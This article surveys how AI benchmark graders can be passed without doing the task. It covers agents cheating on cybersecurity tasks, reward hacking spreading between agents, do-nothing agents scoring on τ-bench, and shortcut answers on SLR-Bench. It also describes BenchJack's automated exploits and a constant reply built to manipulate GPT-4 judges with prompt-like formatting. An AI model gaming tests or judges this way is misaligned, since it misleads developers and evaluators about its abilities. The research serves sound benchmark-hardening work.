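*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this more directly on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Agents based on 22 models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some looked up published solutions or read the answer from the test's own files. Agents that cheated on a task might otherwise have solved it honestly, so 26.1% may understate their ability.

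Telling the agents not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and a warning made four models cheat more.

Cheating also depends on what an agent sees others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Agents may therefore cheat much more often in a group than they do alone.

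Estimates also depend on how reviewers define and detect cheating. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. A language model checks the record of each run, and because it may miss some cases, AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

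## Can pass criteria written as code be met without doing the task?

Often they can. Most of the shortcuts described so far are in the items, but benchmarks for AI agents can also have shortcuts in the grader. These benchmarks set a task, such as changing a customer's booking or fixing a bug, and a program checks the result. The program is a decision rule that outputs "pass" or "fail", so anyone who has the code can simplify it, as researchers do with other decision rules, and work out the least a response must do to pass.

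### Passing by doing nothing

Suppose an online shop tests a customer-service agent on 100 requests. After each conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the expected one. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any required text, such as a price:

pass = (final database = expected database) and (messages contain all required text)

In 60 of the requests, the agent should change something, such as a delivery address. In the other 40, the customer wants something the shop's policy forbids, such as a late refund, and the agent should refuse. After a refusal, the expected database is the same as the starting one, so if the task also has no required text, the agent passes as long as the database hasn't changed. An agent that does nothing therefore passes all 40 of these requests.

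The floor of this benchmark is therefore 40%. A second agent that makes half of the 60 changes correctly but refuses only five of the 40 forbidden requests would score 35%. That is less than the agent that does nothing, even though only the second agent can do any of the work. Scoring the two kinds of request separately would show this difference, because the second agent would get 50% on changes and 12.5% on refusals, while the agent that does nothing would get 0% and 100%.

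### Scores of trivial agents

A researcher can often find such a floor without reading the grader's code, by submitting a few trivial responses:

- no action
- an empty answer
- the same answer to every task
- a list of all possible answers

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) published a checklist for agent benchmarks. They ask developers to report the scores of trivial agents and to check whether a task requires the intended ability and whether passing means that the agent did the task. When they applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks, they found problems with the tasks in seven, the grading in seven, and the reporting in all ten.

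Their best-known result is for τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline and a shop. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks. Zhu's talk *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* gives the same figure for o3-mini-high, a reasoning model. The cause is the same as in the invented shop. Some customers ask for things like a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and in those tasks the grader checks only that the database is unchanged.

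An agent that output all the data it could find did slightly better, scoring 40% on the airline tasks and 9.6% on the shop tasks. The grader checks for the required text anywhere in the agent's messages and ignores everything else, so an agent can pass by including every possible answer.

Repeating the test doesn't expose these agents. One of τ-bench's measures is the share of tasks an agent passes on all *k* attempts. An ordinary agent's score tends to fall as *k* rises, but the agent that does nothing scores 38% for any *k*.

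A constant answer can do even better if the grader doesn't evaluate its content. *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that Berkeley researchers found that the grader for FieldWorkArena, another agent benchmark, doesn't check whether answers are correct.

Some researchers build the trivial score into the scale. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) replaces missing answers with uninformative ones and reports how much of the gap between a trivial baseline *b* and the maximum *a* a model closes:

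(*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

With this formula, an agent that delivers nothing scores about 0. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also records whether each completed run beats the trivial score by a set margin. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the formula would give the GPT-4o agent (35 − 38) / (100 − 38), or about −5%. This score is still hard to interpret, because the agent may have made many changes correctly and failed mainly on refusals.

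Leaving empty responses out of the average creates a different shortcut. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) examined a later version of τ-bench that treats an empty response as a technical fault, retries up to three times, and then drops the run. An agent can therefore raise its score by not responding to hard tasks. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its 150 airline runs with an empty response and still scored 93.3%, the highest of 11 models. When *J-tau* counted empty and malformed responses as failures, the model scored 28.7%, the lowest. It probably failed to respond because it was weak, not as a strategy.

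### Nearly correct responses

*τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, can also check whether an agent took required actions, such as looking up a ticket before refusing a refund. But the airline tasks in the March 2026 release still use only the database and required-text checks, according to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026).

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested the grader on 146 of the benchmark's airline and banking tasks. In 24 of the 50 airline tasks, the correct solution changes nothing in the database. Of those 24, 23 also have no required text, so an agent that takes no actions would get full marks on nearly half the airline set.

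They also tested the grader with responses that were almost right. A program took a task's reference solution and removed one step or slightly changed one value, such as a date. The grader should reject these responses. The program also added harmless steps, such as an extra lookup, which the grader should accept.

On 89 of the 146 tasks, the grader got every case right. On another 33, it rejected the run with no actions but accepted at least one near-miss. It rejected an average of 53% of the near-misses on those tasks, so an agent that skipped a step or got a value slightly wrong would pass about half the time. Testing with only trivial agents would not have revealed this problem. The method resembles dropping features from a probe one at a time, but the researcher removes parts of a correct response to see which ones the grader requires.

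The harmless additions matter because a grader can also be too strict. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 agent runs from four families of benchmarks, some of which use model judges. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). Some graders counted an unchanged database as success, and others rejected correct work that didn't exactly match the expected result.

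### Tests that check too little

In coding benchmarks, the grader usually runs the submitted program on test cases. A program passes if it gives the correct output on those cases, even if it fails on others.

SWE-bench asks agents to fix real bugs in published software. In one task, a function that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values should ignore missing data. The test removes *x* and *y* from the same rows. One agent's fix dropped the missing values from each column separately, which works in the test because both columns stay the same length. If a row is missing only its *x* value, the columns end up with different lengths and the function stops with an error.

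People had checked the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, but earlier work cited by Zhu and colleagues still found wrong fixes passing the tests in about 5% of its tasks. Zhu and colleagues say this put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions in the wrong order. However, many agents on that leaderboard are nearly tied, so small corrections can reorder them. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found that correcting the test errors reorders neighbouring agents in the top ten no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes. The changes in rank are therefore weak evidence that particular agents benefited from the faulty tests.

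KernelBench tasks require fast programs for graphics processors, and the benchmark compares each program's output with a correct program's output on random inputs. For some tasks, random inputs reveal almost nothing about whether a program is correct. One task includes the function relu(*x* − 2), which equals *x* − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. If every input is between 0 and 1, the correct output is always 0, so a program that always returns 0 passes. Another function, mean(softmax(*x*)), converts *n* numbers into positive shares that add up to 1 and then averages them, so the result is 1/*n* for any inputs.

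KernelBench's tests also varied only the numbers in the data, not its shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra test cases, checked them by hand, and ran them on programs that another team had published. The original tests had overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

A grader can also pass an agent because a keyword appears, even if the event the keyword is supposed to indicate never happened. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can attack websites. For one type of attack, its grader searched a log for a particular command but didn't check whether the command had run. This inflated scores by 32.5 points.

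### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

SLR-Bench tests whether a model can infer a general rule from examples. Each of its 1,000 tasks describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

The same rule can be written in many ways, so researchers can't grade the answer by comparing it with a reference rule. They can instead apply the model's rule to the trains and check whether it produces the right labels. But a model can pass this check by writing "train 0 is eastbound, train 3 is eastbound" and so on, which repeats the labels without explaining them.

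In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) catch answers that list trains by name instead of stating a rule. They rename the trains and cars, then check the same answer again. If train 0 becomes train A, it keeps its red car and its eastbound label. A rule that mentions only attributes such as colour treats train A exactly as it treated train 0, so if it passes the first check, it must also pass the second. A list fails the second check because no train is called train 0 any more. The test also catches lists that look like rules, such as GPT-5's answer that a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars, each identified by name.

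The renaming test doesn't catch every way of avoiding the task. A model could write a rule with a separate clause describing the attributes of each eastbound train, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car and two short ones, or a blue car and a long one". This rule would pass both checks even though the model hadn't found a common pattern. To catch it, the grader would need to test the rule on new trains or limit its length.

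The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* gives results for 56 entries, some of which are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. The renaming test caught at least one shortcut answer in 26 of them. The last column of the table is the sum of the other two, which is the score each model would have received without the renaming test.

| Model | Correct rules | Shortcut answers | Score without renaming test |
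|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini (high reasoning) | 79.5% | 8.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano (medium reasoning) | 47.0% | 36.8% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 81.8% | 0.4% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.8% | 0% | 80.8% |
| o3 Mini | 62.2% | 14.0% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 66.0% | 0% | 66.0% |

Without the renaming test, GPT-5 Nano would have ranked above GPT-5. The difference is greatest on the 250 hardest tasks, where GPT-5 Nano found a correct rule for 3% and gave a shortcut answer for 74%. Because the shortcut is visible in the answer, the evidence shows both that the shortcut exists and that a model used it.

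Helff and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which rewards a model whenever a program accepts its response. To test this, they trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding one for passing the first check and the other for passing the check with renamed trains. The first copy's scores on the two checks began to diverge about halfway through training and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale, while the second copy's scores stayed together.

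This is good evidence that training with a weak grader can lead a model to use the shortcut, although it comes from one small model and one type of task. Such training doesn't always have this effect, as two OLMo 3 models that had received it gave no shortcut answers. More reasoning doesn't always lead to more shortcut answers either. GPT-5 Mini gave 0, 32 and 83 at low, medium and high reasoning, but GPT-OSS 120B gave 4, 57 and 11.

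### BenchJack, an automated auditor

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for flaws in agent benchmarks. The agent first reads a benchmark's code to find out how it is scored. It then looks for known classes of flaw and tries to build a submission that gets the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The submission must go through the official grading process and use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

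Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws in eight classes:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The grader runs code that the agent controls.
- A response can influence a model judge by giving it instructions.
- The grader matches text too loosely.
- The grading logic has gaps.
- The grader trusts output that the agent can alter.
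- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving a task. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and a few benchmark-wide flaws caused most of the damage.

An agent's ability to pass tasks without solving them depends on what it knows about the grader. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to do this on terminal tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands. The models saw the task descriptions but not the graders' code. They succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks, while BenchJack, which had read the grader's code, passed nearly all of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks it tried.

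Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent repair the flaws. One round of repairs blocked almost all of the original submissions, but when they ran BenchJack again, it often found another way to pass. Only four of the repairs reduced the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half. Repairs usually failed when the problem was in the basic design, for example when the agent and the grader ran in the same process.

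On four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of auditing and repair reduced the share of vulnerable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. The share reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which test agents on websites and desktop computers. BenchJack found no further way to pass these two benchmarks without doing the tasks, but a different auditor might.

A grader that rejects everything can't be exploited, so a repair can also go too far. Zhong and colleagues therefore accept a repair only if an honest solution still passes. On KernelBench, the reference solution still passed after a repair that also blocked a legitimate way of writing the programs. Having a model write a new solution adds variety to the check.

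### Security or measurement?

Many of the flaws BenchJack found are in software security rather than measurement. An agent that alters the test results has replaced the pass criterion, rather than meeting it without doing the task. Only two of the eight classes of flaw, loose text matching and gaps in the grading logic, concern whether the tests are valid. They were among the main flaws in only two of the ten benchmarks, and in both, the agent could also access the answers.

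One way to tell the two kinds of fault apart is to ask whether the shortcut would still work if the agent couldn't access the grader or the answers. Doing nothing on τ-bench would still work, as would listing the trains on SLR-Bench or returning 0 on some KernelBench tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, by tampering with the tests. Properly isolating the tests from the agent would have prevented this without changing what they check.

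A security hole can raise existing scores only for agents that used it, and a reviewer can look for tampering in the record of a run. A grader that accepts an unchanged database can raise any agent's score. An agent that tries to help, fails to find the booking and gives up can still pass, and the record of its run shows no cheating.

Wang and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be secure by design because models sometimes exploit security holes without being told to. If a benchmark has a security hole or a weak test, someone who has only the final score can't tell whether the agent did the tasks.

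## Why is a judged pass criterion harder to test than a written rule?

Anyone who has a grader's code can read it and work out the least a response must do to pass. Essays, medical advice and research summaries usually have no such code. A person or a model judge decides whether a response is good, and researchers see the verdicts but not the rule behind them. Instead, researchers mainly have to guess at a rule, measure how often it agrees with the judge, and then change the responses to see whether the verdicts change too.

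### What a researcher loses without a written rule

τ-bench's grader has two conditions, and reading them is enough to see that an agent can sometimes pass by doing nothing. A model judge has a prompt and billions of parameters, which nobody can simplify in this way. Asking the judge for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, cite several studies in which models' explanations of their decisions sounded persuasive but had little to do with the actual causes.

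Trivial strategies are also harder to list under a judged criterion. A researcher can try all four constant answers on a test with four options per question, but nobody can try every empty or evasive essay. Researchers have found some constant responses that model judges score highly, but failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

One way to search for shortcuts is to have a model attack the rubric, the written criteria that the judge applies. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) had one model write responses meant to score high on a criterion while violating its purpose. A second model graded them, and a third checked whether the high-scoring ones were exploits. Between 30% and 52% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how the rubric was produced. These rates are rough, because a stronger attacker might succeed more often and a majority of human annotators agreed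 with only 73% of the exploits that the checking model reported.

A program that compares two databases gives the same verdict every time, but a model judge may not. When Roy and colleagues had a judge compare the same two responses again, its choice changed in 14% to 38% of cases, depending on the rubric. The rubric with the fewest changes also produced the lowest agreement between different judges, so a judge can be consistent with itself and still disagree with others.

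Changing the judge therefore changes the pass criterion, even if the benchmark keeps its name. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, originally used GPT-4.1 as the judge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version in a public collection of benchmark code, uses GPT-4o-mini by default.

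A shortcut that works with one judge may fail with another, because judges can differ a lot in what they pass. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On individual lines of medical rubrics, GPT-5 agreed with the majority 93% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 83%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B only 62%. Nearly all of Qwen's errors were passes that the majority rejected.

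Finally, there may be no agreed correct answer to check a judge's verdict against. A researcher can write a new test case to prove that a program accepted a faulty bug fix, but if a judge passes a bland essay, the researcher can only show that other judges would have failed it. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their three-model panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a test of formatting. Model judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with formatting such as headings and lists. Choosing the formatted answer could reflect a bias or a reasonable preference for more readable text. To find out which, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.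 This suggests that those four judges are biased toward formatting, but only relative to the preferences of two readers.

### Fitting a surrogate rule

A surrogate rule is a short explicit rule fitted to imitate a judge's verdicts. Its fidelity is the share of verdicts it reproduces:

fidelity = (verdicts on which the rule and the judge agree) / (all verdicts)

Suppose a judge passes 60 of 100 responses, and a researcher suspects that it rewards length.

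| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 200 words | 52 | 7 |
| 200 words or fewer | 8 | 33 |

The rule "pass if longer than 200 words" agrees with 85 of the 100 verdicts (52 passes and 33 fails), so its fidelity is 85%. The rule "always pass" agrees with 60. The length rule therefore matches 25 more verdicts, which is 62.5% of the 40 that the constant rule gets wrong. As with any fitted rule, the researcher should choose the cut-off using some verdicts and measure fidelity on others.

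Even if the 85% holds on new responses, it doesn't prove that the judge rewards length. The judge might count relevant points and ignore length, and the table would look the same because making more points takes more words.

*MDIA* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from HealthBench Professional, a later medical benchmark related to HealthBench. Its answers of under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 on average, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The developers say the short answers scored lower because they left out facts the rubric required. If they are right, length would predict the scores even if it had no direct effect on the judge's grading.

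*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement on outputs "external fidelity". "Internal fidelity" means the rule also produces its verdicts the same way the original model does. The verdicts alone are enough to calculate external fidelity, but not internal fidelity.

Gajcin and colleagues fitted surrogate rules to two models that judge whether text is harmful. For each text, a language model generated reasons for and against the verdict, and a second check kept only reasons supported by words that had influenced the judge. When one judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful, the reasons for the verdict included "cutting off heads" and those against included the cooking context. The method then merged similar reasons into general rules.

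The rules' fidelity ranged from 57% to 98% across seven datasets. The highest figures are less impressive than they look. For example, fidelity was 95% and 97% for the two judges on SimpleSafetyTests, but that dataset consists of dangerous requests, so a rule that always answers "harmful" would agree with a good judge nearly every time. On XSTest, which mixes safe and unsafe requests, fidelity was 74% and 60%.

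People also struggled to use the rules. Gajcin and colleagues asked 18 coworkers to predict the judge's verdicts on ten XSTest prompts. The half who were shown these rules were right 60% of the time, and the half who were shown rules based on single words were right 58% of the time.

Testing only the surrogate rules can also miss a weakness in the judge they imitate. On a dataset of content-moderation examples, the rules for one judge, Granite Guardian, had a fidelity of 83%. When Gajcin and colleagues pasted unrelated text before and after 100 of the examples, the judge's accuracy fell by 29 points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4.

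### Padding the responses

The researcher can add filler to the 41 short responses, 33 of which failed, to test whether the judge in the invented example rewards length. Many of those 33 should pass once they exceed 200 words if the judge rewards length for its own sake, but they should still fail if it rewards only content.

The researcher also has to regrade the original responses, because some verdicts will change by chance. If 20 of the 33 pass after padding but two pass when regraded unchanged, padding accounts for about 18 of the new passes. The researcher could also run the test in reverse by cutting filler from the long responses.

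The filler has to be free of content, which is hard to ensure. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt for making a model add on-topic sentences that contain no new information and don't change the style. Someone still has to check that the model complied, because a sentence that explains a point more clearly may improve the response. Filler can also make a response worse to read, so a good judge may lower its score.

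Soumik ran this test with 50 pairs of answers, each an original and a padded version about 2.8 times as long. The score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the padded answer minus the share in which it chose the original. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these judges rewarded padding. It was −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, but with only 50 pairs, neither of these two scores differs clearly from zero.

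Soumik also cut 25 complete answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge that only counted words would do this too, so the result is little evidence that the three judges that favoured padding could recognize completeness. GPT-4o and Claude did not generally favour longer answers, so the result shows that they could recognize a more complete one.

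Some benchmarks subtract points for length instead of testing whether the judge rewards it. HealthBench Professional adjusts each score *s*, on a scale where 1 is full marks, for the answer's length *ℓ* in characters:

*s*<sub>adjusted</sub> = *s* − *c*(*ℓ* − 2,000)

With *c* = 0.0000294, an answer of 4,000 characters loses about 5.9 points out of 100. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies the same formula to HealthBench Hard with a larger *c* of 0.0000784. After the adjustment, KMed-31B scores 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 41.2. KMed-31B's answers average about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Without the adjustment, KMed-31B would score about 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39, which reverses their order.

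The right order depends on what the extra 2,400 characters contain, but the formula treats filler and useful detail alike. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which uses a similar correction, reports that the HealthBench Professional adjustment is based on how scores changed with verbosity. More verbose answers may also contain more facts, so this differs from testing the effect of padding alone.

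### Rubrics are only partly written rules

A rubric divides a judgement into separate lines, each with its own points. A line for a medical answer might be "names a suitable drug and gives the correct starting dose". Someone still has to decide whether a response meets this line, even though it looks like a rule.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied how these decisions go wrong by training a small model to satisfy rubrics, with another model as the judge. They collected 53,447 cases in which the judge newly passed a line that all three models on their stronger panel rejected. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

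- The response met only part of the line, for example by naming the drug without the dose (36%).
- The judge credited something the response had not stated, such as a dose it could have inferred (35%).
- The response was on the right topic but made a different claim, such as recommending a related drug (29%).

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, these errors became more common during training. In the medical domain, the share of newly passed lines that the panel rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many errors, but in nearly the same proportions.

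A judge can also apply every line of a rubric correctly and still pass a poor response if the rubric omits something important. Even when a model was trained with the stronger judge, models that graded with the rubric preferred its responses from after training, while models that graded without the rubric preferred those from before. The trained model covered more of the required points but did worse on factual correctness, relevance and conciseness. These losses could be due to flaws in the rubric or could be an acceptable trade-off for completeness, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

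Training on rubrics can make answers shorter. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), it reduced their average length from 683 tokens to 364. The paper cautions that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Researchers can also run a partial-input test on a judge by hiding the response and predicting the verdict from the rubric. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (September 2026), using HealthBench, whose rubrics were written by doctors. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged responses from four other models, one rubric line at a time. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict each verdict from the text of the line, without the conversation or the response.

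The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model had written the responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passed lines and the accuracy on failed lines, so always giving the same verdict scores 50%. Measured by plain accuracy, always giving the most common verdict would score 78% to 89% on the main set of items.

This doesn't show that the judge ignored the responses, because some lines are harder to meet than others. A line that requires an exact dose will fail more often than one that asks for general advice, and a line that describes a fault, such as being repetitive, will rarely apply to a competent response. A classifier could learn these differences even if every verdict were correct, just as a teacher can often predict which exam questions students will get wrong.

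Bagaria and colleagues recognized this problem and ran two further experiments. In one, a model wrote two responses to the same conversation, one meant to meet a rubric line and one meant to violate it. The judge passed the right one and failed the other in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It reversed the verdicts in 17.8% and gave both responses the same verdict in the rest. Coin tosses would get 25% of the pairs right, so the judge was only somewhat better than chance. Some errors may come from the test itself, since another small model wrote the responses, although the researchers inspected the pairs.

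The other experiment reversed the meaning of the rubric line and kept the response the same. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's. This is weaker evidence, because a response can correctly fail both versions of the line. For example, a response that never mentions antibiotics neither recommends them nor advises against them. In most cases where the verdict didn't change, the response failed both versions.

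### Small judges with an answer key

A month earlier, Lin (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion about judges with rubrics in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*. Lin used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two relatively cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered them at three levels of reasoning. The same six configurations graded all the answers three times.

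Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. More expensive judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the same scores. Every judge always gave an empty answer sheet zero, and a sheet of official answers averaged 99% of full marks. The judges were therefore consistent and could handle these two extremes, but no person marked the answers, so the study doesn't show that an examiner would agree with them.

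Lin also removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions to see which parts mattered. Lin measured agreement between judges with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if judges are interchangeable and close to 0 if scores depend on the judge instead of the answer. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed the correlation (0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric). Without the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7 points out of 100, and judges that reasoned more stayed closer to the original scores. The official answer apparently lets a judge compare a response against it instead of solving the problem itself.

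Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. But Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's, and the two models' average scores were almost equal, at 87.5% for Sonnet and 86.8% for Luna. Lin concludes that longer answers to a question scored higher because they covered more of what the rubric required.

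This is reasonable evidence against a large length bias, but a small one is still possible. Sonnet's answers could have had slightly less of the required content and gained a little from their length, leaving the averages equal. Padding Luna's answers would show whether length alone raises scores. Soumik's results don't contradict Lin's, since Soumik's judges chose between two answers without an official answer to check them against.

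### Where the two rubric studies conflict

Lin's finding that the answer explains 95.6% of the variation is compatible with predicting verdicts from the rubric alone, because the figure covers answers to different questions. If a question is so hard that all six configurations do badly on it, their low scores count as variation between answers, but a classifier that saw only the rubric for that question could still learn to predict them.

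The studies conflict on whether a cheap judge with a rubric can be trusted to respond to an answer's content. Bagaria and colleagues' judge often failed to, while Lin's judges did so reliably. The results most likely differ because the studies used different judges and tasks. Qwen2.5-7B is much weaker than Luna or Sonnet, which are small only compared with the most expensive models. Mahmoud and colleagues also found large differences between judges applying the same rubrics. And most of Lin's questions came with an official answer, whereas a HealthBench line may require some medical knowledge to judge.

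Lin's extremes were also easier to tell apart, because an empty sheet and an official answer differ completely, while Bagaria and colleagues' paired responses may differ in only one detail. Running Lin's judges on those pairs would show how much of the conflict is due to the judge.

### Making judgements easier to test

Benchmark developers can give a judge a narrower task, or compare its verdicts with people's, instead of working out what it rewards. Each approach makes some errors easier to find but misses others.

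| Method | What it makes testable | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against a reference answer | Whether the judge accepts rewordings and rejects different answers | Tasks with many good answers, and mistakes in the reference |
| Splitting the judgement into parts | Whether the judge applies each part correctly | Qualities that no part covers |
| Human audit of a sample | How often people would give another verdict | Rare tricks, and responses nobody has written yet |

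In answer matching, a model answers a question without seeing answer options, and a second model checks whether the response means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program using Scott's π, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.98 when it had the reference answer and 0.72 when it had to judge correctness without it. Even a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when given the reference answer.

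The same pattern held on questions that people had to grade. When given a reference answer, recent models agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Without one, more than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers that they passed.

This method works only if the question has one correct answer, apart from rewordings. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the multiple-choice questions they converted, because they were too vague without their options or had several correct answers. The method also doesn't suit translations, summaries or proofs. Some answers are easier to check directly than to match with a reference. For example, if the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, it is easier to find the loop than to compare the drawing with a reference drawing. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could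 fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

Splitting a judgement into parts lets researchers run near-miss tests like those used on τ²-bench. They can take a response that meets one criterion, remove the dose or change the drug, and see whether the judge still passes it. Some parts, such as whether the response contains a particular number, don't need a judge. In Lin's study, the detailed criteria made no measurable difference to reliability once the judge had the official answer, but they could still help a researcher find which requirement a judge is misapplying.

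Human audits can test a judge on any kind of response. For HealthBench, OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of doctors. The Decoder reports that the model agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. That supports using GPT-4.1 as the judge, but a different judge would need a new audit.

A small audit gives only a rough error rate. If people disagree with eight of 100 randomly chosen verdicts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A random sample can also miss a shortcut entirely. If 1% of responses use some trick to pass, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The trick may become much more common once developers train models to score well with that judge, so an audit of older models' responses is weak evidence about newer models' responses.

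## Which empty or superficial answers do model judges accept?

Several research teams have given model judges responses with no relevant content, so that every pass is an error. Verdicts on essays are harder to check because people may disagree about whether an essay deserves to pass. Judges reject many of the empty responses, but some have accepted a punctuation mark as the solution to a maths problem, and one reply, repeated for every prompt, outscored the best verified models on three popular benchmarks.

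### The same reply to every prompt

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three benchmarks with a "null model", a program that returns the same text for every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, a version of GPT-4 compares each response with a reference model's response and picks the better one. On MT-Bench, the GPT-4 judge scores each response from 1 to 10.

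The first replies tested praised themselves or claimed to meet the grading criteria, and they won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

They then wrote a reply that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt. A judge receives its instructions, the question and the responses as one block of text, so a response that looks like part of the instructions can confuse the judge about what it is comparing. They also added an opening passage to the reply and changed it at random, keeping the changes that made GPT-4 more likely to favour the reply. They used at most ten prompts from a public dataset for this, and none from the benchmarks.

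| Benchmark | Prompts | Constant reply | With optimized opening | Best verified model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 805 | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 500 | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 80 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

This is more a security hole than a flaw in what the benchmarks measure, so it doesn't mean published scores were too high. But a developer could have submitted a useless model and topped the leaderboard. In tests with Llama 3 models as judges, appending the text to GPT-3.5's real answers also pushed win rates above 90%, and these altered answers would be harder to spot than a constant reply.

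Without the optimized opening, the reply won only 2.9% of comparisons judged by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and 0.4% of those judged by the 70-billion-parameter version. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models are less easily misled because they are worse at following instructions. With an opening optimized for each judge, the reply won about 95% of comparisons with both.

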